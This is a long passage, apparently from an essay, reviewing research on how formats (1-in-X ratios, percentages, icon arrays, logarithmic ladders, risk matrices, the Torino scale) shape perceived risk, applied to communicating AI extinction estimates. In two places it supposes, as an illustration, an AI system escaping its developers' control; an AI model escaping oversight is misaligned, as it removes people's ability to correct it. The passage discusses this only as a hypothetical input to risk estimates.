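A format that makes a risk seem larger may still leave decisions unchanged. Sirota and Juanchich, in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, tested this with three experiments on 1,912 people in Britain. The first used the Kenya trip again, with a malaria risk of either 1 in 13 or 10 in 130, and asked whether people would cancel. In the other two, a doctor recommended a steroid that could cause depression or hallucinations, and people decided whether to take it. (The risk was real, and so was the choice of format. The National Health Service website gave it as 1 in 20, and the leaflet in the packet as 5 in 100.)

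| Experiment | Cautious choice after "1 in X" | Cautious choice after the equivalent count |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the trip | 39.3% | 30.8% |
| Refuse the steroid | 53.0% | 41.2% |
| Refuse the steroid, second sample | 57.6% | 56.6% |

Across the three experiments, the effect on perceived probability was 0.36, and the odds of a cautious decision were 1.32 times as high after "1 in X". Sirota and Juanchich also say that the format produced 12 extra cautious decisions per 100 people. This seems to be an arithmetic error, since the percentages above imply 6 or 7.

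The third experiment found almost no effect, although its sample was the most representative of the three and roughly matched the British adult population. Unlike the second, it also compared 1 in 20 with 10 in 200 rather than 5 in 100 and put the decision on a separate page from the scenario, so the reason for the weaker result is unclear.

Later evidence makes an effect on decisions look even less likely. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, ran two experiments with 1,318 people, varying both the format and the severity of the outcome. People tend to judge severe outcomes as more likely than mild ones at the same stated probability, and the experiments tested whether the 1-in-X format strengthens this bias. The format raised perceived probability by about as much for severe outcomes as for mild ones, so severe outcomes in the 1-in-X format seemed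 most likely. But the format didn't affect yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept a treatment.

If the same pattern holds for AI, the "1 in X" format and the severity of the outcome will together make "a 1 in 200 chance of human extinction" seem more likely than either would alone, but the statement may still not change anyone's mind about policy. The pattern may not hold, though, because extinction is far more severe than Ebola and few people have ever had to make a decision about it.

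### Denominator neglect and other explanations

Denominator neglect means paying attention to the number of cases and ignoring the total they come from. It would make 5 in 1,000 more alarming than 1 in 200, which is the opposite of what Pighin's team found.

Other experiments do seem to show denominator neglect. Pighin and colleagues cite work in which people preferred a lottery with a 10-in-100 chance of winning to one with a 1-in-10 chance. In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi reported that people could judge a death rate of 1,286 in 10,000 (12.86%) more dangerous than one of 24.14% when the higher rate was given with a smaller denominator, and so a smaller count. But the lottery players saw both formats side by side, which readers of a risk estimate seldom do. And Yamagishi's participants saw the denominator only at the start of the session, so they may have lost track of it rather than ignored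 it.

*Frequency or total number*, a study of how people perceived COVID-19 risks, may explain some of the conflict. It compared equivalent frequencies with different denominators and found "qualified support" for denominator neglect. People seemed to group denominators into broad bins, such as 1 to 1,000 and 10,000 to 100,000, and to perceive a difference only between denominators in different bins. If so, rewriting 5 in 1,000 as 50 in 10,000 could change how large a risk seems, but rewriting 5 in 1,000 as 1 in 200 should not. Binning therefore doesn't explain the 1-in-X effect.

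The comparison of 3 in 48 with 10 in 160 counts against another idea, that people feel safer as one of 1,000 than as one of 200 because a threat seems diluted in a larger group. The larger group made no reliable difference in that comparison.

*Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, a conference poster by Savadori and Pighin, tested two further explanations in ten preregistered experiments. One was that "1 in 50" leads people to imagine a single victim and empathize with them, while "20 in 1,000" suggests an anonymous group. The evidence went against this explanation. Participants reported no more empathy after reading one format than the other, and the effect was no stronger in people with more empathetic personalities or when researchers asked participants to put themselves in the victim's place.

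The other explanation was availability, which means that people judge something more likely when examples come to mind easily. Participants found 1 in 50 easier to visualise than 20 in 1,000, and said they could think of real-life examples more easily. They found 3 in 50 no easier to visualise than 60 in 1,000, which fits the earlier finding that the effect occurs only when the numerator is 1. Savadori and Pighin conclude that availability is the main cause.

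Their results don't fully support that conclusion. If ease of recall drove the effect, one might expect it to differ between COVID-19, which everybody can picture, and an obscure tick-borne infection, but it didn't. People also took equally long to produce an example for each format. Feeling that a ratio is easy to picture may accompany the higher rating without causing it.

The failure of the empathy explanation suggests that the "1 in X" format will also make the risk of extinction from AI seem larger. If the format worked by making readers imagine one unlucky person among 200, it should have less effect on estimates of extinction, which has no single victim. People also found "1 in 50" easier to visualise whether they read it as a bare ratio or as one person in a room of 50.

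### Percentages in the pandemic

Pighin's team and Sirota's compared one kind of frequency with another. Most AI researchers state their estimates as percentages. Statisticians and psychologists at Cambridge ran a large test of percentages in 2020, while they were advising designers of COVID-19 risk calculators. In one experiment from *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, British adults imagined that they had received an estimate of their risk of dying if they caught the virus. Each person saw five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, in a single format, and rated them on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", scored from 0 to 100.

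For the four risks from 1% to 20%, "x in 100" produced ratings about 10 points higher than percentages did, "x in 1,000" about 13 points higher, and "1 in x" about 30 points higher. The format had a smaller effect at 0.1%, the smallest risk tested, so it is unknown how far the gap narrows at 0.01% or one in a million.

The researchers worried that people who saw a percentage might simply move the slider by that share of its length, such as a fifth of the way for 20%. They therefore had another group rate percentages on an 11-point scale, and the answers hardly changed except at 20%. This is only partly reassuring, because people could also match percentages to 11 evenly spaced points.

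The gap this study found between percentages and counts out of 100 or 1,000 contradicts the reviews, which graded the evidence for no difference as "strong". The study came out in 2021, too late for the reviews to include it. The same team also found a gap in a separate experiment, where people rated 120 out of 1,000 about 7 points higher than 12% and found it slightly less clear. Their worry and trust did not differ significantly. The reviews' grade rests on only six findings, and small studies can easily miss a gap of this size. Counts probably make a risk seem somewhat larger than percentages do, but the 1-in-X format has a much larger effect.

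Much of the gap disappeared when people had more information than the number alone. When they saw only the number, they rated the same risk higher as a count out of 1,000 than as a percentage, at every level of risk. When they could compare it with the risks for men of various ages, the formats differed significantly only for the 1% risk. When they read a description of the person at risk, the format made little difference, and the description could affect their ratings more than the number did. They rated a 0.1% risk to an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition higher than a 20% risk to a healthy 30-year-old man.

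Estimates of AI risk usually come with a scenario and a speaker, and often with a picture of a robot. Any of these could influence people more than whether the risk is written as 0.5% or 5 in 1,000.

People in the pandemic study also agreed more closely about what percentages meant than about what frequencies meant. For risks of 5% and below, ratings varied less among those who saw percentages than among those who saw frequencies. In interviews, half of the 14 people asked found frequencies hard to understand, and some said they would have to convert them into percentages.

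Percentages below 1%, however, need decimals. A large study in Ancker and colleagues' review found that people remembered whole-number percentages best and did worse with each extra decimal place. In another of the Cambridge experiments, participants asked to report the risk they were looking at were less likely to get the percentage right when it was 0.01% than when it was 2%. When they gave a number of people out of 10,000 instead, the size of the risk made no clear difference to their accuracy. The researchers recommended using mainly percentages, with a single count out of 10,000 beside them to balance the impression they give. Under that advice, the estimate would read "0.5%, or 50 in 10,000".

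### Simple and natural frequencies

Advocates of frequencies often say that research has proved them easier to understand. The best evidence for this concerns natural frequencies, which are several counts from the same group, laid out so that a reader can work out what a new piece of evidence implies. A simple frequency only rewrites a percentage as one count out of a total, such as 5 in 1,000.

Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, give an example about a virus. Of 1,000 people, 10 are infected, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 who are not infected, 95 also test positive. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? The counts make this a matter of adding and dividing:

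8 ÷ (8 + 95) = 8 ÷ 103 ≈ 8%

With percentages, the same information is a 1% infection rate, an 80% chance of a positive test for an infected person and a 9.6% chance for anyone else. The reader then has to know Bayes' theorem:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 8%

Natural frequencies improve people's success at this kind of problem, but most still fail. Schulz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants, some of them doctors, got the answer wrong. In their own trial with 329 students, 36.2% answered correctly with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. In the odds format, a positive test multiplies the odds by 8, so 10 to 990 becomes 80 to 990. When there was a second positive test, 10.6% answered correctly with odds and 4.9% with natural frequencies.

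Natural frequencies could help explain how a warning sign should change an estimate of AI risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 1,000 possible futures end in extinction, and that an AI system escapes its developers' control within the next five years in 4 of those 5 and in 95 of the other 995. An escape then happens in 99 futures, 4 of which end in extinction, so it raises the chance of extinction from 0.5% to about 4%. Readers could see from the counts why an alarming event might raise the risk eightfold and still leave extinction unlikely. In medicine, counts like these come from testing patients, but for AI risk somebody would have to make up all of them, and opponents could dispute each one.

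Natural frequencies help people combine pieces of evidence, but a reader given only "5 in 1,000" has nothing to combine. The success of natural frequencies therefore doesn't show that "5 in 1,000" is clearer than "0.5%".

### Testing the advice to say "1 in 5"

People who advise on communicating AI risk sometimes recommend saying "1 in 5" rather than "20%", arguing that percentages feel like school mathematics. The Open Notebook's *Fat Chance* (2021), a guide for science writers that draws on the work of psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, similarly suggests writing 90 percent as 9 out of 10.

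There is little support for the claim that stating a probability as a frequency helps people understand it. In the review by Ancker and colleagues, studies of whether people could find or remember a number had mixed results. In one of the more credible studies, people were better at picking percentages out of a table than counts. According to Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, the 1-in-X format makes risks harder to compare. A bigger X means a smaller risk, so a reader who wants to compare the superforecasters' 1 in 260 with somebody else's 1 in 10 has to remember this and then divide. The two estimates are easier to compare when written as about 4 in 1,000 and 100 in 1,000.

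The advice does reliably affect how large the risk seems. One of the five risks in the pandemic study was 20%, and people rated it about 30 points higher on the 100-point slider when it was written as "1 in 5" than as "20%". A speaker who wants to inform an audience rather than alarm it needs some reason to think that the higher impression is more accurate.

If many people treat small risks as zero, a format that makes risks seem larger, such as "1 in X", could correct the error. But the experiments mostly report averages, which can't show whether the format affected people who had been ignoring the risk or those who were already exaggerating it. Pighin and colleagues could not be sure whether "1 in 200" made people overestimate or "5 in 1,000" made them underestimate. They leaned towards overestimation because people who also saw an icon array gave ratings close to those for "5 in 1,000".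 Sirota and Juanchich cite a later study in which people estimated the probability on a numerical scale, and there the 1-in-X format produced the larger overestimate.

The advice also distorts some probabilities more than others. Pighin's team found no difference between 2 in 5 and 40 in 100, so a speaker who wrote 20% as "1 in 5" and 40% as "2 in 5" would probably exaggerate the smaller risk but not the larger one. The gap between an optimist's estimate and a pessimist's would then seem narrower than it is. Designers of patient leaflets are already told to avoid the 1-in-X format, and Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found strong evidence for doing so. Avoiding it seems right for AI estimates too, at least where the aim is to inform.

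### Five futures in a thousand

Another possible advantage of percentages for AI is that they don't force the reader to ask "5 in 1,000 of what?" This problem arises with The Open Notebook's own example, a 90 percent chance that climate change will shrink the economies of the world's poorest countries over the next century. Rewritten as "9 out of 10", this could easily make readers think that nine out of ten poor countries will suffer.

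For a one-off event, a frequency such as "5 in 1,000" can refer to a thousand imaginary futures or a thousand predictions. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 0.5% to each of 1,000 different events, about five of them will happen. Real predictions can be checked, but only a forecaster with a very long record at such low probabilities could honestly offer this version. Imaginary futures are easier to explain, though they may suggest that somebody has run a thousand simulations and counted the results.

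None of the experiments described here tested either wording. Two came close by treating a single case as one of an imaginary set. Pighin's study presented one traveller's risk as a draw from a jar of 200 or 1,000 balls, and the 1-in-X effect persisted. The pandemic researchers asked some participants how many out of 100 people "exactly like" a described person would die, but those participants were supplying the numbers, and in that task frequencies produced lower estimates than percentages. Both cases also concerned a familiar kind of harm to one person, and readers already know that some travellers catch malaria and most do not.

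Researchers could test the effect of wording directly and cheaply by describing the same extinction estimate to separate groups as "a 0.5% chance", "a 1 in 200 chance" and "extinction in 5 of 1,000 possible futures". Further groups could see a figure ten times higher in each wording. The researchers should ask how large the risk seems and how many people die in the five futures. Anyone who answers "five" has read the estimate like a drug's side-effect rate, as 5 in every 1,000 people.

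## Experiments on pictures: icon arrays, logarithmic scales and risk matrices

Readers of "a 5 in 1,000 chance" have to imagine the thousand. A picture can show all thousand, which is one reason designers of health leaflets like pictures. But smaller probabilities are harder to fit in a picture, and the usual solutions have their own problems.

### Icon arrays

A designer can show a 0.5% risk as an icon array by drawing 1,000 squares in 25 rows of 40 and colouring five of them. Readers can then judge the proportion by eye.

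The plain squares matter because people who see only numbers often lose track of the total. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which participants were told that 5 of 100 patients who took a drug died, compared with 80 of 800 who didn't take it. The drug halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but anyone who compares 5 deaths with 80 and ignores the totals will think it did far better. Among participants who saw no picture, 71% of those with low numeracy (skill with numbers) overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy. Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Fracture Probability*, credits icon arrays with reducing this error, known as denominator neglect.

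A designer who is short of space, or who wants to alarm people, may draw only the affected icons. The review by Ancker and colleagues grades the evidence on this and several related choices:

| Picture | Compared with | Perceived probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected icons only | Full array | Larger | Strong |
| Affected icons only | Count such as 4 in 100 | Larger | Strong |
| Full array | Percentage or count | Smaller | Strong |
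| Full array beside a count | Count alone | No difference | Strong |
| Bar chart | Full array | Larger | Moderate |

Of the ten findings behind the first grade, five showed the effect and five showed no difference. Dropping the unaffected icons also didn't make people more worried than a plain count did. Still, a poster with five burning Earths and no intact ones would probably make a 0.5% risk look bigger than it is. Small print giving the total might not correct that impression, since in one experiment even putting the total in bold red type beside the icons made no difference.

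Replacing a number with a full icon array makes a risk seem smaller, but adding the array beside a count doesn't change how large the risk seems, perhaps because people who see both rely on the number. Printing both therefore looks like the safer choice for informing readers about AI risk without swaying them.

Icon shape didn't affect perceived probability in the three findings that compared shapes, but each icon in those comparisons stood for a patient. For extinction, each icon would have to stand for a possible future, perhaps drawn as a small globe, and the array would need a caption explaining this.

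### Grids, bars and moving pictures

Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, tested seven ways of presenting risks as low as 0.4 in 100. They randomly assigned 858 people in Britain, mostly mothers and pregnant women, to one format each: arrays of 10 or 100 human figures, arrays of 10 or 100 circles, bar charts, pie charts, or words. Each participant made four comparisons, picking the larger of two risks each time.

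People who saw the 100-person array answered correctly 97.5% of the time on average, and the next best format scored 95.8%. Each group had between 101 and 136 people, so the gap is about two people per question, which is too small to show that either format is better. The ten-person array was clearly worse when the risks were 2 and 4 in 100, with 15% of the people who saw it choosing wrongly, compared with 2% for the 100-person array. Both risks amount to less than half of one figure in an array of ten.

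The 100-person array has the same difficulty with 0.4 in 100, but it still did best when people compared that risk with 2 in 100. Bradley and colleagues also asked people how surprised they would be if the event happened to them. For the two smallest risks, people expected to be less surprised when they saw arrays than when they saw bars, pies or words, and their answers varied less from person to person. Arrays apparently made rare events seem a little less remote.

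The sample was unusually well educated, with 86% having been to university. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey by Durand and colleagues in which people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes, understood bar graphs better than icon arrays and preferred bar graphs. The case for using icon arrays with the general public is therefore weaker than their popularity suggests.

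Animation might improve icon arrays by showing that chance decides which cases are affected. Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012), in *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, tested eight animated arrays and two static ones on 4,198 Americans. Participants imagined choosing between two equally effective treatments for thyroid cancer. Both caused fatigue in 11% of patients, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 14% and the other in 16%. In some versions the coloured squares appeared one at a time. In others they started scattered across the grid, then shuffled or drifted down into a block.

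No animation worked significantly better than a still picture with the coloured squares grouped at the bottom. Among people with higher numeracy, 85% of those who saw the still picture chose the better treatment, compared with 68% of those who pressed a button to shuffle scattered squares. About three-quarters of people with lower numeracy chose correctly, whichever version they saw. Two animations playing side by side may have distracted people more than one would, so the result might not hold for a single estimate of AI risk. But *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024), a review of research on health risks, found no strong evidence that animated or interactive graphics improve on static ones.

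### Running out of room

A grid of 1,000 icons can show a 1 in 200 risk as five coloured icons, and a 1 in 1,000 risk, the smallest it can show, as one. A 1 in a million risk needs 1,000 such grids, with only one coloured icon among them. Printed one to a page, the grids would fill both sides of every sheet in a 500-sheet ream.

Ancker and colleagues describe an experiment in which icon arrays with more icons in total made people more worried about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones.

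One remedy is a magnified inset. The designer draws 1,000 squares, enlarges one of them, and shows that it contains another 1,000, of which one is coloured. Each enlargement divides the probability shown by 1,000, so two grids can show a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that would otherwise take a thousand grids. Storytelling with Data's *don't let your axis scales distort the story*, a guide for chart designers, recommends a zoomed-in view over a logarithmic axis when small values matter, because it preserves the reader's sense of proportion, but this is a practitioner's judgment, not a test result. Ancker and colleagues grade about twenty comparisons involving pictures for their effect on perceived risk and worry, and none of them concerns magnifiers. One danger is that a reader who looks only at the enlarged part will see 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000.

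A risk ladder, which takes up less space, is a line with the risk marked on it, often alongside other risks for comparison. If the ladder runs evenly from 0 to 100%, a 0.5% risk is almost indistinguishable from zero, so designers often cut off the top. Most people who discussed this in interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* accepted the cut if the picture made it obvious and explained it. The cut made sense for COVID-19 because hardly anyone's risk of dying exceeded 30%. Estimates of AI risk have no such ceiling, so a ladder that stopped at 1% would put 0.5% halfway up but leave out many of the best-known estimates.

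### Logarithmic ladders

A logarithmic ladder avoids the cut, because it has room for small risks as well as large ones. The COVID-19 researchers showed people a 12% risk of death on either an evenly spaced or a logarithmic ladder. They expected the risk to seem larger on the logarithmic one, where the mark sits higher, but the average ratings were 40 and 39 out of 100. Worry and self-rated understanding didn't differ significantly either. Trust was slightly lower with the logarithmic ladder (4.0 against 4.2 out of 7). The researchers call this difference significant in their discussion, but their analysis gives p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

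Another group saw a risk of 0.1%, which is much more relevant to communicating AI risk, but some of them received a faulty graphic and the researchers dropped the analysis. The 12% result is a poor substitute because 12% is easy to see on either ladder.

The interviews were less encouraging. Of 29 people, some of them health professionals, 21 found the logarithmic scale confusing or thought it misrepresented the risks. One complained, "The 12% has been manipulated to look higher!" An audience that suspects AI companies or campaigners of exaggerating could easily react the same way.

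Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that one logarithmic design, the Paling scale, makes risks seem larger and more worrying than the 1-in-X format does, which itself inflates perceived risk. But the Paling scale also marks familiar risks along the line for comparison. In the one finding where both groups saw these familiar risks, it made no difference whether they appeared on the line or as 1-in-X figures, so the familiar risks, rather than the logarithmic scale, may have caused the effect.

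### Logarithmic charts of an epidemic

Most research on how people read logarithmic scales concerns charts of growth. In spring 2020, newspapers and governments published charts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, some with linear vertical axes and some with logarithmic ones. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 100 deaths to 1,000 takes up the same height as one from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second adds ten times as many deaths. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the line bends only when the growth rate changes. Epidemiologists find that useful, but other readers can take a flattening line to mean that fewer people are dying.

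In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans the same national death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or over the next six days. Their regression results imply that about 84% of people with the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% with the logarithmic one. On a similar question about an invented disease, where nobody could rely on the news, the figures were 92% and 10%. People who saw the logarithmic chart also made worse predictions of the death toll a week later.

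It is less clear whether the axis changed opinions. William Ryan and Ellen Evers, in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (2020), reported that logarithmic charts made COVID-19 seem less dangerous and reduced support for government measures. Education weakened these effects without removing them. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (2020), surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April and found essentially no difference in support for confinement or in when people expected to return to work. A third group, who saw no chart, gave similar answers. Over half of the respondents gave confinement the highest possible score, which left little room for any chart to raise support.

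In simple comparisons of the two axes, Romano and colleagues found no reliable difference in support for closing businesses, how long to keep them closed, willingness to wear masks, or support for a tax to pay for masks. This is closer to the Canadian result than to their own conclusion that the axis altered policy preferences. That conclusion depends on differences that appear only after statistical adjustment for other factors, including whether people had understood the charts. Because the axis had a huge effect on understanding, the adjustment partly compares the few people who could read a logarithmic chart with the many who could read an ordinary one, and these groups probably differ in other ways. The evidence that logarithmic charts confuse people is much better than the evidence that they change what people want governments to do.

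Scientific training doesn't remove the confusion over logarithmic scales. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, found that 22% of the papers published in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 had at least one logarithmic axis. When they surveyed members of the main American society of ecologists, 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for graphs with linear axes.

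These studies don't carry over directly to a picture of AI risk, because people judge the slope of a growth chart but the height of a mark on a ladder of probabilities. A logarithmic scale flattens the slope and raises the marks for small risks. On a metre-high ladder running from 1 in a million to 100%, 0.5% is 62 centimetres up, so someone who takes height for probability will read it as 62%. Treating equal distances as equal amounts would therefore make an epidemic look too mild and an AI risk look too large. If communicators use a logarithmic ladder, they should print the actual probability at every mark.

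### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Each hazard goes in a cell, so a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster are in opposite corners. Governments and companies routinely use risk matrices, but until recently hardly anyone had run experiments on whether people understand them.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 British adults, using a matrix modelled on the one in Britain's National Risk Register. The matrix has five likelihood levels (below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%), with each boundary five times the one before. Participants answered 18 questions about hypothetical floods, such as which of two risks a council had reduced more.

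In the first experiment, a standard matrix did no better than a short paragraph of text. A matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did slightly better than the text, with 7.75 correct answers against 7.21.

The second experiment changed the labels on the axes. Some people saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups read that each level was five times the previous one. The first group averaged 7.61 correct answers and the second 10.39, by far the largest effect in the study. The effect remained when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading the larger labels directly from the axis. The unfamiliar labels may have made the simplest questions, such as naming the likelihood of a risk, very slightly harder.

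Labels from 1 to 5 hide the multiplication. Moving a risk from 25% to 5% removes 20 percentage points, and moving one from 1% to 0.2% removes less than one, but both look like a single step down. The labels do more harm when people multiply them to rank hazards, which is a common shortcut. Suppose that impact also rises fivefold with each level:

| Hazard | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
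| Lowest likelihood, highest impact | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 625 = 625 |
| Middle likelihood, second-lowest impact | 3 × 2 = 6 | 25 × 5 = 125 |

With the short labels, the unlikely catastrophe ranks below the moderate nuisance, although the catastrophe is five times as serious. The same arithmetic ranks risks like AI catastrophe too low.

Even with better labels, a risk matrix would group very different risks together at the ends of its scales. The lowest likelihood level puts 0.1% and one in a billion in the same row. The highest impact level, which Sutherland and colleagues labelled "catastrophic", has no upper limit, so human extinction would be in the same column as a very bad flood. A matrix for AI would need more rows at the bottom and at least one more column for outcomes from which humanity can't recover.

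### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have had to explain small chances of disaster to the public for decades. In 1999 they adopted the Torino scale, which the planetary scientist Richard Binzel had devised. It works like a risk matrix, except that astronomers look up the result for the public. They estimate the probability that an object will hit Earth and the energy it would release, find the matching region on a chart, and publish a whole number from 0 to 10.

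| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Chance effectively zero, or object too small to do damage |
| 1 | Green | Routine discovery, no cause for public concern |
| 2–4 | Yellow | Merits astronomers' attention; 3 and 4 mean at least a 1% chance of local or regional destruction |
| 5–7 | Orange | Serious but still uncertain threat of regional or global devastation |
| 8–10 | Red | Certain collision with local, regional or global effects |

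The levels aren't ordered by expected harm. A certain collision that would flatten one city scores 8, while a large object that might end civilisation scores at most 7.

The Torino scale's most prominent use was for 2024 YR4, an asteroid probably between 40 and 90 metres across that astronomers discovered with a telescope in Chile in December 2024. By late January 2025 NASA put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 above 1%, and the asteroid was rated level 3. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and the European Space Agency's at 2.8%. Within a week, new observations had cut NASA's figure to 0.004%, and the asteroid returned to level 0.

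When an asteroid is going to miss, its estimated chance of impact usually rises and then collapses. Early observations leave a long band of places where the asteroid might be on the day. If the band is 100 Earths long, includes Earth, and every position is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1%. Better observations might shorten the band to 32 Earths, and if Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Eventually the band no longer includes Earth, and the chance drops to nearly nothing. The published wording for level 3 says that new observations will most likely move the object to level 0. The drop therefore doesn't mean the 3.1% estimate was a mistake. A run of such estimates would be wrong only if impacts followed much more or less often than about 3 times in 100.

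### A Torino scale for AI

An equivalent scale for AI would first need an agreed way to rank outcomes. Impacts can be ranked by energy because damage roughly follows it. No similar measure covers both an AI-assisted pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and a permanent loss of human control that kills nobody, so ranking one above the other is a moral judgment. It might be more honest to use two separate scales.

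Agreeing on the probabilities would be even harder. NASA and the European Space Agency worked from shared observations of the same object, and their estimates came within 0.3 percentage points of each other. On a scale with a boundary at 1%, the superforecasters' 1 in 260 would fall below it and Hinton's 10% to 20% above it. Anyone who published a single level would be taking sides. They could instead publish a level for each group's estimate, which would lose the Torino scale's attractive simplicity but show people how wide the disagreement is.

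Astronomers also know how often to expect impacts in general. Among themselves they use the Palermo scale, which compares a particular object with this background:

Palermo value = log₁₀(P ÷ (f × T))

In the Palermo formula, P is the object's chance of impact, f is the yearly frequency of impacts at least as powerful, and T is the number of years until the possible collision. When its estimated risk peaked, 2024 YR4 was about 0.7 times as likely to hit as all other objects of its size or larger combined over the same period, which gives a Palermo value slightly below zero. An equivalent value can't be calculated for AI catastrophe because nobody can supply f.

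Even a scale with good estimates needs some way for the level to come down. A few more nights of telescope observations can rule out an asteroid impact predicted for a particular date. No single observation could rule out AI catastrophe, which has no predicted date, so the level might stay the same for decades. The United States had this problem with the colour-coded terrorism alerts it introduced in 2002. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle of five colours, and the government abandoned the system in 2011.

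An AI scale would probably work better if its levels depended on events that outsiders could verify, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, and a named body decided when one had occurred. The public could then see why the level changed. But the scale would no longer measure probability, and people would still have to judge how much each event should change their estimate.

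## Comparisons, time periods and numbers of lives

Most people can tell that a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worse than one of 1 in 10 million when they see both, but people who see only one react much the same to either. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, found this when they told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, the average insurance premium people would pay was the same at 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. It also barely changed between 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000, so the problem isn't limited to extremely small probabilities.

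### Giving a number something to stand beside

Kunreuther and colleagues explain the result using the psychologist Christopher Hsee's concept of evaluability. A number has low evaluability if people can't tell whether it is good or bad without something to compare it with. Each person saw only one probability, and all the probabilities seemed small.

Numbers of lives can also be hard to judge on their own. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment by Paul Slovic's team on airport safety equipment. Some people judged equipment that would save 150 lives, and others judged equipment that would save a percentage of those 150. People who saw only one version valued saving 98% of the 150 more than saving all of them. It is hard to say whether 150 lives is a lot, but 98% is obviously close to the maximum.

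Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman compared chemical plants with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents, to make people sensitive to the differences between plants. They concluded that people need fairly rich context, including scenarios along the probability scale that evoke their own feelings about risk. A driver with a sense of how dangerous driving is can ask whether a plant is more or less dangerous. Comparisons also appeared to help people judge the lowest risks in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a study by Cambridge researchers.

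But comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. Sunstein cites several surveys in which the same people considered different levels of risk but hardly distinguished between them. In one, over 40% of respondents would pay the same amount despite a large change in the chance of death. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. The payments were hypothetical, and real spending might track the risk better. Still, someone who reads that one estimate of AI risk is 1 in 1,000 and another is 1 in 100 will probably see that the second is worse without feeling that it is ten times worse.

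### Reactors and meteors

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of reactor accidents under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No American commercial reactor had had an accident that released much radioactivity, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the risk. They drew fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could combine to cause it. They then estimated the chance of each step.

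A new regulator had replaced the Commission by the time the results came out as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its executive summary compared 100 reactors, the number expected by about 1980, with other hazards in the United States:

| Event that kills 1,000 or more people | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 in 25 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 50 years |
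| Explosion | 1 in 120 years |
| Fire | 1 in 200 years |
| Release of toxic gas | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Aeroplane crash | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The match between the last two rows was irresistible, and the text drew attention to it.

The comparison with meteorites left out most of the harm because it counted only people who would die soon after an accident. Elsewhere in the same summary, the team estimated that an accident with a 1-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That would be about 5,000 cancers over 30 years, and a meteorite would cause no equivalent delayed harm. The team also believed that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five either way, a narrow margin for an accident nobody had seen.

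After complaints from Congress, the regulator asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The regulator's chairman sent Congress the outcome in January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). Lewis's group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but thought it had greatly understated their uncertainty. Lewis considered the summary a public statement that reactors were safe, rather than a summary of the research. The regulator withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

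The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected only part of the study. It accepted the reviewers' praise for the fault-tree method and supported wider use of it. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a severe accident. According to the commission's history *The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen's team had correctly identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and the accident restored the team's reputation. The team's summary had put the chance of a core melting in any of 100 reactors at 1 in 200 a year. That figure would have prepared the public for Three Mile Island far better than the comparison with meteorites did.

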